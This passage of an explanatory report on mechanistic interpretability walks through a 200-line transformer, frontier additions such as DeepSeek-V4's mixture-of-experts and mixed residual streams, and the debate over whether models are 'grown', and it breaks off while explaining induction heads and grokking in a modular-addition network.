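# Simple code, learned structure: what interpretability has found inside transformers

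## What is in the code of a transformer?

A transformer is a type of neural network, a program that turns an input into an output by combining it with a large set of adjustable numbers. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and nearly every large language model since then uses some version of it, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The program is short, but a large model has hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers or more, set by training rather than by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Because the program is short and the learned numbers are so many, people often describe the transformer as simple in code and opaque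 in what it learns, or as something that developers grow rather than build.

The code for a complete transformer can be short. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a single Python file of about 200 lines. It trains a very small transformer on 32,033 first names and then prints invented ones, such as kamon, vialan and keylen. The file uses no machine-learning library, so it contains all the code for the model and its training. With a few small simplifications, it follows GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

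### The path of one token

A language model works on tokens, which are the units a program cuts text into. Large models have vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens, mostly words and pieces of words. microgpt has 27 tokens, which are the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name. Its one task is to assign each of the 27 a probability of being the next token, given the tokens so far.

In the name "emma", the second m follows the start marker, an e and an m, and the correct next token is a. The code cannot do arithmetic on a letter, so it looks up a row of 16 numbers for m in one table and a row of 16 numbers for "fourth position" in another, and adds the two rows. The sum is the token's embedding, a list of 16 numbers (a vector) that depends on both the letter and its position. A small function then rescales the vector to a standard size. The code repeats this step before each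 later stage to keep the numbers from growing or shrinking out of range.

From this point on, the vector is called the residual stream. Each later stage reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back rather than overwriting what is there. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier stages have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers pass information through it. They also point out that its individual entries need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model with identical behaviour.

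The next stage, attention, is the only place where information from earlier letters can reach the current one. The code multiplies the vector for the second m by three different matrices and gets three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. It has already done the same for the start marker, the e and the first m, and has kept their keys and values. It then cuts each of these vectors into four pieces of four numbers, one piece for each of four attention heads, and each head works separately:

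score of position t = (query · key of t) / √4

weight of position t = exp(score of t) / sum of exp(score) over all positions so far

output of the head = sum over positions of (weight of t × value of t)

The dot in the top line means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing the products, which gives a large number when the vectors point the same way. The softmax function in the middle line turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. A head therefore returns a blend of the values at earlier positions, in proportions set by how well the query matches each key. As an example of what the model might learn, Karpathy describes a query at the second m that matches vowels, so that the key of the e scores high and information about the e flows forward. The file itself doesn't assign any head to vowels.

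The code multiplies the joined outputs of the four heads by a final matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own slice of that matrix and adding each head's result separately, so an analyst can study heads one at a time. They also show that a head's work splits into two parts. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it copies from them and in what form.

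After attention comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes only the current position. It expands the 16 numbers to 64, replaces the negative ones with zero, and contracts the 64 back to 16, which the code again adds to the stream. Each of the 64 hidden units is a neuron. *Transformers for software engineers*, a Made of Bugs post by an engineer on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, describes what one neuron does. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own list of input weights and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. It then multiplies its own list of output weights by that number and adds them to the stream. A neuron does nothing else, so any complexity in the layer comes from adding up many of them.

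A final matrix turns the 16 numbers in the stream into 27 scores, one for each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To generate a name, the program shifts the probabilities slightly towards the likelier tokens, draws a token at random according to the result, and feeds it back in as the next input. It repeats this until it draws the end marker.

The rest of this report refers often to weights and activations. A weight, or parameter, is one of the numbers in the model's tables and matrices. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while the finished model runs. An activation is a number or vector that the model computes while processing an input, such as a neuron's output or the residual stream at the second m, and it changes with the input.

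### Counting the weights

Because the file states the shape of every matrix, anyone can count the weights by hand.

| Part | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Position embeddings | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| Attention (query, key, value, output) | 4 matrices of 16 × 16 | 1,024 |
| MLP | 64 × 16 and 16 × 64 | 2,048 |
| Output scores | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Total | | 4,192 |

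Karpathy's *microgpt* has 4,192 weights, about half of them in the MLP. One function fills every weight matrix, drawing each number from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.08. The embedding row for the letter q, the query matrix and the output weights of neuron 40 all start as random numbers drawn this way. The program fixes the seed of its random-number generator, so two people who run it get the same starting weights. A different seed would change the starting weights and, as a result, the trained ones.

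### The training loop

Training turns the random initial parameters into a working model by repeating one cycle 1,000 times. Each step takes one name, runs the model at every position, and compares the predictions with the letters that follow. The loss, which measures the error, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. It is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The step averages the loss over the positions in the name.

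The program then computes each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It records every arithmetic operation along with its local rate of change, then multiplies those rates backwards from the loss, using the chain rule of calculus. In a small example from Karpathy, L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. A small increase in a raises L by four times as much (three times through the product and once directly), and a small increase in b raises L by twice as much. In microgpt, the same method covers thousands of operations, but only of six kinds: addition, multiplication, powers, logarithm, exponential and the zeroing function of the neurons.

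Finally, the program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An optimiser called Adam sets the size of the move. For each weight, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The step size shrinks steadily towards zero over the run.

Karpathy reports that the loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. Blind guessing among 27 tokens would give the starting value, since −log(1/27) is about 3.3. The final value corresponds to guessing among roughly 11 equally likely tokens, which is a modest gain. Training uses 1,000 names, about 3% of the list, and the program makes up to 4.2 million separate adjustments to its weights, none of them chosen by a person. If none of those names is long enough to reach the sixteenth position, that position's row in the embedding table has a gradient of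 zero at every step and keeps its random starting values.

### What a frontier system adds

In the comment at the top of the file, Karpathy calls it the complete algorithm and adds, "Everything else is just efficiency." The claim holds up well for older models. The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a program in about 3,000 bytes of C that runs GPT-2 but does not train it. In *nanochat*, Willison (2025) describes another of Karpathy's projects, a small but complete chat system with training, inference and a web interface in around 8,000 lines. Most of the growth from 200 lines to 8,000 comes from things a user would expect of a product, and the transformer itself is still small.

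*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two current frontier models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. The larger has 1.6 trillion weights, about 380 million times as many as microgpt. DeepSeek's public repository for that model contains a folder of code for running it, a handful of files of at most 13.1 kilobytes each, and dozens of weight files of 13.9 gigabytes each.

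One way to sort the additions is to ask whether each would change the model's output if arithmetic were exact and the weights were held fixed. Those that would not change it affect only speed, and much of the engineering is of this kind. Processing thousands of numbers at once on a graphics chip computes the same sums as microgpt's one-at-a-time loop, and so does spreading the work over thousands of chips. The serving library vLLM has separate versions of its DeepSeek-V4 code for NVIDIA and AMD hardware, both written to run the same model. Making a model larger also changes little in the code. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers and a residual stream of 12,288 numbers, while microgpt has one layer and a stream of 16, but in the code these are two constants at the top of the file.

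Other additions do change the function. The most widespread is the mixture-of-experts layer, which replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A handout from Oakland University on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss code lists 128 experts per layer, with four active at a time. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses about 3% of its weights, 49 billion, to process each token. Usually a small learned component picks the experts. The first few layers of DeepSeek-V4 instead use a fixed table that assigns each token in the vocabulary to its experts, as NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.model* documents. It is unusual for engineers to set part of the routing in advance like this, but the table doesn't specify what an expert will do with the tokens it gets.

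DeepSeek-V4 also changes the residual stream. In microgpt each stage computes

new x = x + F(x)

where F is the attention or MLP block. DeepSeek-V4 carries several parallel copies of the stream (four, according to NVIDIA's summary of the official code) and computes

new X = B X + C F(A X)

Here X stacks the copies, A blends them into a single input for the block, C distributes the block's output among them, and B mixes the copies with one another. The model computes A, B and C partly from the input. The entries of B are never negative, and each of its rows and columns sums to one, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that training often became numerically unstable without this constraint. With a single copy, B can only be the number 1, and the formula becomes very close to the ordinary one. For interpretability, the change means that anyone who wants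 to follow what an early layer wrote must trace it through a mixing step at every later layer, and the mix differs from one input to the next.

In large models, changes made for efficiency can also change the algorithm, as attention shows. In microgpt every head compares the current token with every earlier one, which takes a great deal of computation when the text runs to a million tokens. DeepSeek-V4 compresses the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries, and in some layers reads only a selection of those. On texts of a million tokens, this reduces the computation per token to 27% of what DeepSeek's previous model needed, but the output differs from what full attention would give. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that followed in September and makes further changes. It has 40 layers, and for attention over the whole text, the upper 20 all compute their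 keys and values from the output of layer 20, rather than from their own inputs as microgpt's layer does. This saves nearly half of the work of reading a prompt. The model also has a separate memory of 196 billion weights, of which it uses a small part at a time. One of the shortcuts used in serving it rebuilds some stored activations only approximately, with a loss of quality that the report calls negligible.

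DeepSeek-V4 also changes the training, using a different optimiser, Muon, and much larger batches of text. After next-token training comes post-training, which turns a text-continuing model into an assistant. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, runs microgpt's loop on curated conversations instead of names. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek-V4 does this separately for mathematics, coding and other domains to produce a set of specialist models, then trains one final model to match the specialists' probabilities on text that it generates itself. Karpathy argues that all this is still training on documents, some of which the model wrote. That describes the mechanics fairly, since the gradients and updates work as before, but the quantity that training minimises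 no longer measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote.

Karpathy writes that the additions leave both "the core algorithm and the overall layout" unaltered. He is right about the layout, since DeepSeek-V4 is still a stack of attention and feed-forward blocks that read from a residual stream and write to it. He is right about the algorithm only in a loose sense, because mixture-of-experts layers, compressed attention and a mixed residual stream all compute something that microgpt's function does not. A frontier model is still simple in the narrower sense that each step of its computation has a formula that fits on a page and that a patient reader can follow, though the software around the model is large and hard to write. DeepSeek has published those formulas for its models.

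### Reading a trained model and intervening on it

An experimenter with full access to a model's code and weights can inspect the system's whole state and restart any run from exactly the same point with one number changed. Neuroscientists can seldom do either with a brain. Interpretability research uses this access in two ways.

One method is to read activations. In microgpt, one added line of code could store the outputs of the 64 neurons at every position, and an analyst could then run all 32,033 names and look for patterns. For example, neuron 17 might be active only after vowels. Made of Bugs likens this to stepping through an unknown binary in a debugger, where every value is visible but it is hard to find a higher-level description that helps a person predict what the program will do.

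The other is to intervene by changing an activation while the model runs and observing the output. Three forms of intervention recur in the literature, and each is a small edit to Karpathy's file.

Ablation removes a component, for instance by replacing the output of one attention head with zeros or with its average over many inputs. If the loss on names rises sharply, the model was relying on that head.

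Activation patching replaces an activation with the one that the same component produced on another input. Suppose microgpt reads "am" in one run and "em" in another. The current letter is m at the same position in both, so the residual stream there starts out identical, and any difference in the prediction must come through the four attention heads. Copying all four head outputs from the "em" run into the "am" run would reproduce the "em" prediction exactly. Copying one head's output at a time shows how much of the information about the earlier letter each head carries.

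Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. An analyst might average the stream over names that end in a vowel, subtract the average over the other names, and add the difference to the stream while the model generates new names. If more of the new names then end in vowels, that direction influences endings.

Reading activations alone cannot establish that a neuron influences the model's predictions. Suppose neuron 17 tracks vowels perfectly, but its 16 output weights are all zero. Its activation would carry perfect information about vowels and have no effect on the predictions. A less extreme version of the problem arises when two activations rise and fall together because both depend on the same earlier letter. The record of activations is the same whether both affect the output or only one does. An intervention separates these cases by changing one quantity, keeping the input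 and all the weights fixed, and letting the rest of the computation run. Any difference in the output is then an effect of the change.

The results of interventions can also be misread. If two heads carry the same information, removing either one may do little damage, which can make both seem unimportant. Setting an activation to zero can also put the network into a state that no real input produces, and part of the damage then comes from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the component. Patching is often safer because it inserts a value that the model computed on some input.

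## Why does the code not tell us what a trained model does?

The usual answer is that nobody wrote the mechanisms that produce the model's behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei repeats a favourite remark of his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah compares a model's architecture to a scaffold and its training objective to a light. Engineers design both, and the model's internal mechanisms grow on the scaffold towards the light. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares them to a tomato plant in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. A gardener can plant the seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how the plant works.

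The claim is that a person could know every line of the code that defines and trains a model and still be unable to say what steps the trained model takes to reach its answers. This claim is older than ChatGPT. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They thought researchers understood the code far better than the networks it produced.

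### From code to weights

*Understanding understanding* (2020) writes a network as a function y = N(x, W), where x is the input, W is the set of all weights and y is the output. The code defines N, but each setting of W gives a different function from inputs to outputs, and training chooses W. In Karpathy's microgpt, the model with random weights guesses among 27 tokens and the trained model invents names, though both run the same lines of code.

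A reader of the code alone can therefore learn only what is true for every setting of the weights. For example, microgpt cannot use a letter more than 16 positions back, and it can move information between positions only through attention. But the code contains no information about which letters tend to follow which.

In the blog post *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*, the writer chose W instead. They took a simplified GPT-2 design, with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and spent an evening filling in every weight so that the model would continue the sequence aabaabaab. All but 26 of the model's 344 weights are zero, and the rest are 1, −1, 1024 or −1024.

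The sequence follows a simple rule: write b after two a's, and a otherwise. At each position, the query matches the keys of the current letter and the one before it, so softmax gives each a share of one half. The value is 1 for an a and −1 for a b. If r is the head's output, then

r = ½ + ½ = 1 after two a's

r = ½ − ½ = 0 after one a and one b

score of a = 1024 × (1 − r), score of b = 1024 × r

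apart from a leftover 1 from the embedding, which is too small to matter. In the writer's test, the model got 27 out of 27 predictions right. The weights also allow a prediction about inputs that never occur in the sequence. After two b's, r is −1, the scores are 2048 and −1024, and the next letter should be a. The program does print an a when the writer gives it bbbbb.

None of this is in the code, which is as ordinary as microgpt's. Swapping the two rows of the token table, a change to four numbers, would make the same program continue bbabbabba. The model is transparent because one person chose every weight and could write the reason next to it. Compilers that translate short programs into transformer weights produce models that are transparent in the same way.

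A transformer with 32 billion weights, none of them chosen by a person, needs hardly any more code than microgpt to compute its output, but its weight file is nearly eight million times as large. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, microgpt's 4,192 weights take up about 8 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 200-line program, while 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes.

File size is a crude measure of how much there is to explain, though. Before training, the 32 billion weights are random and already fill 64 gigabytes, yet a few lines of code and a seed could regenerate them. Trained weights can be redundant too. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review, mentions a study whose method could predict as many as 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%.

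### What "simple code" leaves out

Training is itself a program, and the code, the data and the random seed together determine the trained weights. Getting the same weights twice takes more care on thousands of chips, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers, but it is possible in principle. It is therefore a little misleading to contrast the simple code with the complicated weights without mentioning the data, which is most of what went into the weights.

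Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network is complicated largely because the world is. They use balloons as an example. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No short rule generates these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. The same goes for thousands of other kinds of object. On this view, the code for a language model can be only 200 lines long because it doesn't include the trillions of tokens of text from which the model learns such facts.

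With the data included, the recipe determines the model but still doesn't explain how the model works. The only sure way to find out what the recipe produces is to follow it, and the result is again a large set of numbers. But the recipe is useful in other ways. Lillicrap and Kording point out that someone who knows the architecture, objective and learning rule can build a different system for a different task, whereas someone with only the trained weights can do little beyond the task those weights already perform. Knowing the objective also partly explains why a model has some ability, since the ability lowered the loss, but not how the model does it.

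A transformer's code is like the interpreter for a language such as Python, which is a program that runs other programs, and the weights are like a program it runs. A person could know every line of the interpreter and still have no idea what an unfamiliar program will do. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Olah compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory. He argues that an analyst has to study both, since the meaning of an instruction depends on what is in the memory it operates on.

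We can learn more about a trained model from an ordinary transformer's code than we can learn about a program from its interpreter. The transformer carries out the same multiplications and additions in the same order for every input of a given length, whatever its weights are. An interpreter puts almost no limits on the programs it runs, which may branch, skip steps or loop forever.

The comparison is too hopeful in another respect. An unfamiliar binary normally began as source code, which a programmer divided into functions with separate jobs, and a reverse engineer can try to recover that division. A trained network has no such source code. Training adjusted all the weights together to lower the loss, and Amodei stresses that nothing in the process aims to make the result legible to people. Researchers therefore have to find out whether the weights divide into parts with separate jobs,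 rather than assume it.

### Three senses of "opaque"

*Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, describes a black box as something whose internal components "can't be observed or easily understood". These are two separate claims, and the second is ambiguous.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can look inside it. The public can't do this with the models behind ChatGPT, but only because OpenAI keeps their weights private, and its own staff presumably have access, as Trott, who studies language models, notes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*. Anyone with the weights and the input can also replay every step of the model's computation. A *Guardian* editorial from New Year's Day 2019, quoted at length in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), was wrong to say that this is impossible even in principle, unlike for an airliner crash, where investigators can in theory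 reconstruct each small step that led to it. But a neural network's computation has billions of steps, and there is no agreed way to describe what they do together. People on both sides of the argument can miss this difference between replaying the steps and understanding them. Trott reports that a reviewer criticised one of his manuscripts on the ground that researchers already know, more or less, how transformers work.

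A model might also be opaque because nobody can describe it briefly. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe, which a player can master with three rules despite its 255,168 possible games, with Go, for which nobody has found a short set of rules that plays well. When they wrote, attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had stalled at around 100,000 weights, and people still couldn't understand the compressed networks. Lillicrap and Kording expected more general systems to be even harder. This is good evidence against a short description of everything a model knows, since facts about particular things, such as balloons, don't compress, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanisms that use those facts. The method for looking up a word in a dictionary takes one sentence to explain, however long the dictionary is. Short descriptions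 of mechanisms may exist, though finding them is provably computationally hard for some versions of the problem.

Finally, a model is opaque if people can't predict its behaviour from its weights. They can find its response to a new prompt by running it, but they can't work out the response faster by looking at the weights of a large model, or establish that the model will never respond in a certain way. Each run covers only one prompt, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten tokens. Most of Amodei's practical worries concern this kind of opacity. He writes that developers can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, only by trying it, and that businesses keep AI out of some high-stakes work because nobody can set firm limits on its errors.

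People can predict what a trained model will output without knowing how it computes the answer. For example, Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest possible transformer that adds ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. They returned models with 6,080 and 1,644 weights, and other entrants have since made far smaller ones. Anyone who can add can predict what the 1,644-weight model will print for nearly every sum, without knowing how its weights carry a one. The contest has a separate category for models whose weights a person sets analytically. One such model, *TinyAdder*, has 36 parameters by a lenient count, in which a direct copy counts as zero and a value sent to many places counts once. Its mechanism is known because its designer had to work it out before setting the weights.

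In a cellular automaton, every cell of a grid follows the same short rule, so the description is brief and complete. But for many such rules, the only known way to find the pattern after a thousand steps is to compute every step.

### Objections to the plant metaphor

Trott has used the "grown, not made" metaphor but has mixed feelings about it. He likes that it allows for human involvement, since people grow plants, while conveying that they have less control over the result than they would when making a toaster. He dislikes that it doesn't identify what is unknown, or why. He prefers a plainer statement, roughly that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but often don't know why it ends up doing other things or how it does them.

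Another worry is that describing models as "grown" hides the decisions people make about them. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* and Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* both argue that describing AI in human terms draws attention away from the people who build and deploy it. Neither piece is about the word "grown", but the same worry applies to it. A company chooses its training data, its objective and the answers it rewards in post-training, so saying that a model grew that way is a poor excuse when it gives dangerous advice.

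The tomato comparison is also misleading about where the information comes from. Whether a plant bears tomatoes or beans depends on the genome in its seed much more than on soil or water. A model starts as random numbers that contain no information about language, and it learns from text that some people wrote and others selected. Developers can also resume training from an earlier saved version of the model with one thing changed, which a gardener can't do with a plant.

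Defenders of the metaphor can accept most of this. Amodei's own footnote lists what a grower controls, including the species, water, sunlight and trellis, and gives architecture, broad type of data and training algorithm as the AI counterparts. Farmers are responsible for what they sell even though they don't design its cells. The metaphor describes mechanism well, because no engineer decided what any particular neuron in a large model would do. It is a weaker account of behaviour, because developers choose a good deal of that on purpose. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", which goes slightly too far for the same reason. A company that trains a model on mathematics problems and rewards correct answers has specified quite a lot of what the model will learn, though not the method it will use.

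Growing networks is also only the current practice. Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire says on Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that he wants developers to be able to design them instead. Developers can already do this for very small tasks, as the hand-made transformer shows.

### What "emergent" means

When Amodei calls a model's mechanisms "emergent", he means that they arose in training and that nobody designed them directly. This doesn't imply that they appeared suddenly or that they are anything more than the weights and the arithmetic.

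Much of the research literature uses "emergence" differently, for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Jason Wei and colleagues popularised this usage in 2022. Three-digit addition is a standard example. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) recount in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a model with 6 billion weights scored 1% on one such test, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. A later study found that some of these jumps turn into gradual improvement under a measure that gives partial credit. Even a real jump would show little about the inside of the model. Krakauer and colleagues point out that an ordinary program may also fail until its last missing piece is in place and then suddenly work.

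They want to reserve "emergent" for a third meaning, which comes from physics. In this sense, a property of a system is emergent if a few large-scale quantities are enough to describe and predict the system's behaviour without the small-scale details. An engineer can predict the flow of water from its pressure and density without tracking its molecules. Being a product of training is not enough, and they would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed it into the network.

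Amodei sees the emergence of a model's mechanisms as a reason the model is hard to understand, whereas emergence in the physicists' sense would make it easier to understand, because there would be a short description that did not mention individual weights. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be described the way a gas can, since the atoms of a gas are interchangeable while each brain cell has its own history. The same doubt applies to trained weights. Krakauer and colleagues similarly distinguish "knowledge-out" systems such as gases, in which complex behaviour comes from simple, near-identical parts, from "knowledge-in" systems such as brains and language models, which absorb structure from a complex environment. Learning adjusts every part of a knowledge-in system individually, so a large-scale description is not guaranteed to work. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*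 (2025), a survey, explains that researchers therefore need more than a rising benchmark score as proof of emergence. They have to find the simpler structure inside the network and show that the network uses it.

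## How does an algorithm form in a network that was given none?

Researchers have found the structures that carry out two algorithms, shown that the networks use them, and watched them form. One algorithm continues repeated text, and language models learn it early in training. The other adds numbers, in a small transformer trained only to add. In both cases, researchers saved copies of the network (checkpoints) at intervals during training and took the same measurements on each copy. Both kinds of network improve abruptly at their task, but in the adding network the mechanism behind the improvement forms gradually over thousands of training steps.

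### The induction circuit

If a story mentions Mrs Dursley and the word "Mrs" comes up again a page later, "Dursley" is a sensible guess for the next word. More generally, when a text has contained the tokens A B and A appears again, B is a good guess for the next token. Elhage and colleagues worked out how a two-layer transformer without MLPs makes this guess. It uses two attention heads, one in each layer.

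The head in layer one, a previous-token head, attends at every position to the token just before it and copies information about that token into the residual stream. If each word is a single token, the stream at "Dursley" then contains information about both "Dursley" and the preceding "Mrs". The head in layer two, the induction head, computes its keys from this stream. At the later "Mrs", its query matches the key of any position that follows an earlier "Mrs", so it attends to "Dursley". Its value and output matrices then raise the score of whichever token it attends to. If "Mrs" has not occurred before, the head attends to the start marker and has almost no effect.

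A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. This particular circuit needs two layers, because the key at "Dursley" has to depend on the token before it, and only an earlier attention layer can bring that information there. Karpathy's microgpt has one layer, so training could not produce this circuit in it.

The rule works for any A and B, so Elhage and colleagues tested the model on a string of random tokens repeated three times. The statistics of English don't help predict such a string, yet the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence. The researchers also multiplied out the weight matrices along the path through both heads. As the account requires, one product gives a high attention score when two tokens are the same, and the other raises the score of the attended token. In this small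 model, an analyst can recognise the algorithm in the weights without running the model.

Another model can get the same behaviour from a different circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of such a circuit in GPT-2, which adds position embeddings to its residual stream as microgpt does. In this circuit, an earlier head finds the previous "Mrs" and copies its position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one and attends to the token there.

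### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion weights. They wanted to explain in-context learning, the ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Since the loss is −log p, a difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

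Induction heads appear in the same interval, which for the large models is the first 1–2% of training. The change is big enough to show as a bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models don't form induction heads, and their loss curves don't have the bump.

Predictions for individual words also fit the account. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models become much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name has already appeared. They become worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Unlike a general improvement in language skill, a copying mechanism would produce that error.

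Even so, two things that appear together may share a cause. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could blend the key of one position with the key of the position before it:

key used at position j = s × (key of j) + (1 − s) × (key of j − 1)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests a modified transformer in which each attention head blends the key of each token with the key of the token before it. Each head learns the proportion during training. The blend supplies the information that normally comes from a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a single layer should be enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

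The most direct evidence comes from ablation, in which the researchers removed attention heads more than 50,000 times across all their small models and checkpoints. In models without MLPs, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the heads clearly contribute, but how much is harder to measure because removing a head also changes what the MLPs compute from its output.

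Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, so their evidence for those models is the timing, measured at only about 15 checkpoints, and some examples. In the 40-layer model, one head that copies repeated random tokens also attends to the matching word when the text gives the same sentence in English, French and German. On lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the digit encodes a category, another head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. These heads seem to run a looser version of the same algorithm, matching on meaning rather than on exact tokens.

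Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest a rival explanation, that the interval may be when a model first becomes able to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several new circuits, and in a large model the others might contribute more to in-context learning. We can fairly safely conclude that induction heads help with in-context learning in models of every size, but it was a conjecture in 2022 that they account for most of it in large models. Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) wrote in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that relatively little was still known about how varied these heads are and how they emerge.

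### Addition on a circle

The adding network gives a much more complete picture because it has only one task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 40 + 90 = 130, so the answer is 130 − 113 = 17. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons. Each number is a separate token, and nothing in the code relates token 40 to token 41. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and held out the rest.

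The trained network places the numbers on circles. For a whole number k, which Nanda and colleagues call a frequency, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding 1 to a therefore rotates the point by k/113 of a full turn. Adding 113 returns the point to where it started, so numbers with the same remainder after division by 113 share the same point.

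To add two numbers, the network combines their angles by the identities taught in school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and neurons compute these products approximately. The last matrices then compare the result with every possible answer c, and add up the comparisons over several frequencies:

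score of c = sum over frequencies of cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Take a = 40 and b = 90 at frequency 14. The point for 40 has gone round 560/113 times, which leaves it 108/113 of the way round the circle. The point for 90 is at 17/113. These positions add up to 125/113, or 12/113 after dropping a full turn. The point for 17 is also at 12/113, so the angle in the formula is zero and the cosine is 1.

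Frequency 14 alone would be a poor guide, though, because 25 gets a cosine of 0.998 and nearly ties with 17. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies, and together they separate the candidates:

| Frequency | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
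| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. The table weights all frequencies equally, but the trained network gives frequencies 42 and 52 more weight than the rest.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network adds with the sines and cosines in its activations, since finding them there would not prove that it does. They wrote the output scores as a sum of waves and deleted one frequency at a time. Deleting any of the five made the loss much worse, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions slightly worse. They also removed from the MLP's output the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give.

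The explanation is nearly complete. A simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency describes 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raises the loss by only 3%. The other 79 neurons fit less well, and the embedding table contains a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly use. This is still one of the most thorough explanations of a trained network, and it shows that gradient descent can turn random weights into a method a mathematician would recognise.

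### Memorising first, generalising later

This network reaches perfect accuracy on its training pairs early but fails on most others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on pairs it has never seen quickly rises to almost perfect. This delayed jump is called grokking. The accuracy curve alone suggests that the network learns addition around epoch 10,000.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could check whether the network was memorising or adding by rotation at different points in training. They computed a "restricted" loss, using only the five frequencies, and an "excluded" loss, using everything else. Removing the five frequencies should barely raise the loss on the training pairs if the network has only memorised them, but should raise it sharply if the network adds by rotation. The two measures divide the training run into three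 phases.

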